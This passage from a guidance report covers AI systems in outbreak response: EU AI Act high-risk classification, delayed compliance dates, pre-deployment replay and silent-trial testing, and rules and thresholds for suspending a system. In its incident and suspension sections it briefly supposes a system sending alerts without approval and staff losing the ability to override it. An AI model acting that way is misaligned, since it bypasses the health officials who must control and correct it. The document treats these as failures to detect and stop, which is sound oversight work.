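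The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples that help classify outbreak systems. None of the examples is about an epidemic, so the classifications in the table are inferences.

| Use in an outbreak | Probable status | Closest example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning social media for signs of disease | Not high-risk | Software that looks for early signs of disasters, including on social media |
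| Mapping risk so that staff can decide where to station ambulances | Covered but exempt | Weather-risk analysis that analysts and a commander evaluate |
| Recommending where to send emergency medical teams | High-risk | A wildfire system that recommends how to allocate staff |
| Ranking patients in an emergency department | High-risk | Triage software |

The second and third rows are hard to tell apart. People make the final decision in both, but one system prepares information and the other gives a clear recommendation. A map with one district in red may be much the same as a recommendation to send a team there.

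It is also unclear whether an outbreak investigation team counts as an emergency service. The Act leaves this largely to national law. The Commission suggests the term may include operation centres that manage information on disaster risk and forecasting, so some EOCs could qualify.

A developer can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding human approval, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid it either. In Yang and colleagues' invented outbreak, the agent that scans social media would probably fall outside the category on its own. But if the last agent recommended where to send ambulances, the Commission would treat all the linked agents as one high-risk system.

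The Act and AI-GUARD can rank the same systems in opposite orders. PAHO puts its example of an emergency department triage tool in Tier 2 and national outbreak detection in Tier 3. Under the Act, the triage tool would probably be high-risk, while outbreak detection without a link to dispatch would not. An EU health authority could therefore use a national outbreak system without having to test its accuracy under the Act's high-risk rules, and would need its own approval procedure to require that test.

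The dates have changed as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules.

| Systems | Date the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including dispatch and triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products listed in Annex I, or their safety components | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

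An older system has to comply sooner if its design changes significantly. Otherwise, a dispatch system that a health ministry starts using in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply. The law firm Steptoe notes that the delay doesn't cover the Act's transparency duties, which generally apply from 2 August 2026.

The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the timetable. The classification guidelines were still a draft after the summer's consultation, and the compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. An authority buying a system now should record why it thinks the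 system is or isn't high-risk, and check again when the final version is published.

### Tests before deployment

A system's tier and legal category do not show whether it can assess an outbreak. PAHO recommends obtaining error rates, calibration results and a description of the test data from the vendor, but the authority also needs to run tests on its own material.

Testing can start by replaying past outbreaks. Testers give the system each document in the order in which officials received it, with web search switched off, and record its assessment at every stage. In a replay of the Ituri outbreak, the system would receive 20 negative Ebola tests before the result from Kinshasa. A good assessment would keep the event open and recommend testing for related viruses.

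The replay is fair only if the model didn't learn the outcome in training. Testers should use outbreaks that began after its training data ends, and first ask it about them without supplying any documents, to check whether the training data included them. Changing place names helps a little, but a model may still recognise a famous epidemic. An authority's best material may be its own unpublished records, especially of alarming reports that turned out to be false. Each new model may have been trained on more recent outbreaks, so the authority needs new cases when it repeats the test.

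The next step is a silent trial of the kind Yang and colleagues propose. Human analysts should record their own judgements without seeing the system's output, and whoever compares both with what happened shouldn't know which came from the system. Staff should also check some of the signals that both the system and the analysts dismissed.

A few weeks of silent running can show how many false alarms the system raises and how long staff take to check its drafts. Measuring how many real threats it misses takes much longer. The system would have to catch 29 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of them. A province with ten real threats a year would need almost three years, so provinces or countries would have to pool their results to get an answer sooner. An authority that can't wait for this evidence should keep its existing surveillance running after deployment.

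Exercises test the staff and the system together. Besides the drills with planted errors, the authority should switch the system off without warning during an exercise and measure how long the team takes to produce the next situation report by hand. It should run this drill at night at least once, because the person who knows how to suspend the system may work only during the day.

### Conditions for suspension

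PAHO's incident protocol has three levels, each with a suggested response time. An authority must complete the protocol before it deploys a Tier 3 system.

| Level | Example from the encephalitis outbreak | Suggested response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | A reviewer corrects one wrong case count before anyone uses it | Five business days |
| 2, moderate | The model repeatedly counts one province's suspected cases as confirmed | 48 hours |
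| 3, critical | False "low" ratings hold back the national response, or staff lose the ability to override the system | Immediate |

These response times are too long for an EOC that issues a report every eight hours. It would issue six more reports in 48 hours. If the five business days allowed for a minor error included a weekend, it would issue 21 reports before it had to respond. A better rule would require a response to a Level 2 incident before the next report goes out.

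PAHO requires immediate suspension if a critical incident occurs, staff can no longer override the system, a moderate incident remains unresolved after its deadline, or performance falls below a threshold set in advance. The threshold matters most because the outbreak may have spread widely by the time staff can prove that the system missed many cases.

The authority has to choose the threshold for suspending a system itself. Suppose a developer promises that no more than 1% of figures are wrong, and staff check 100 random figures a week. They could suspend the system if they find four or more errors in a week. If the true error rate is 1%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the rate has risen to 5%, it would happen in about three weeks out of four. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but interrupt the work more often.

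Some failures, such as the system sending an alert without approval, justify suspension after a single case. Others affect only one function. For example, if the risk levels are unreliable, the authority can switch them off and keep the translations, provided the two functions work separately. PAHO also requires a documented plan for returning to manual work.

The duty officer should be able to suspend the system without anyone else's approval and without first proving that it is faulty. Restarting it should be harder than suspending it. After a moderate or critical incident, PAHO requires an analysis of the cause, a new AI-GUARD assessment and formal approval from the oversight authority.
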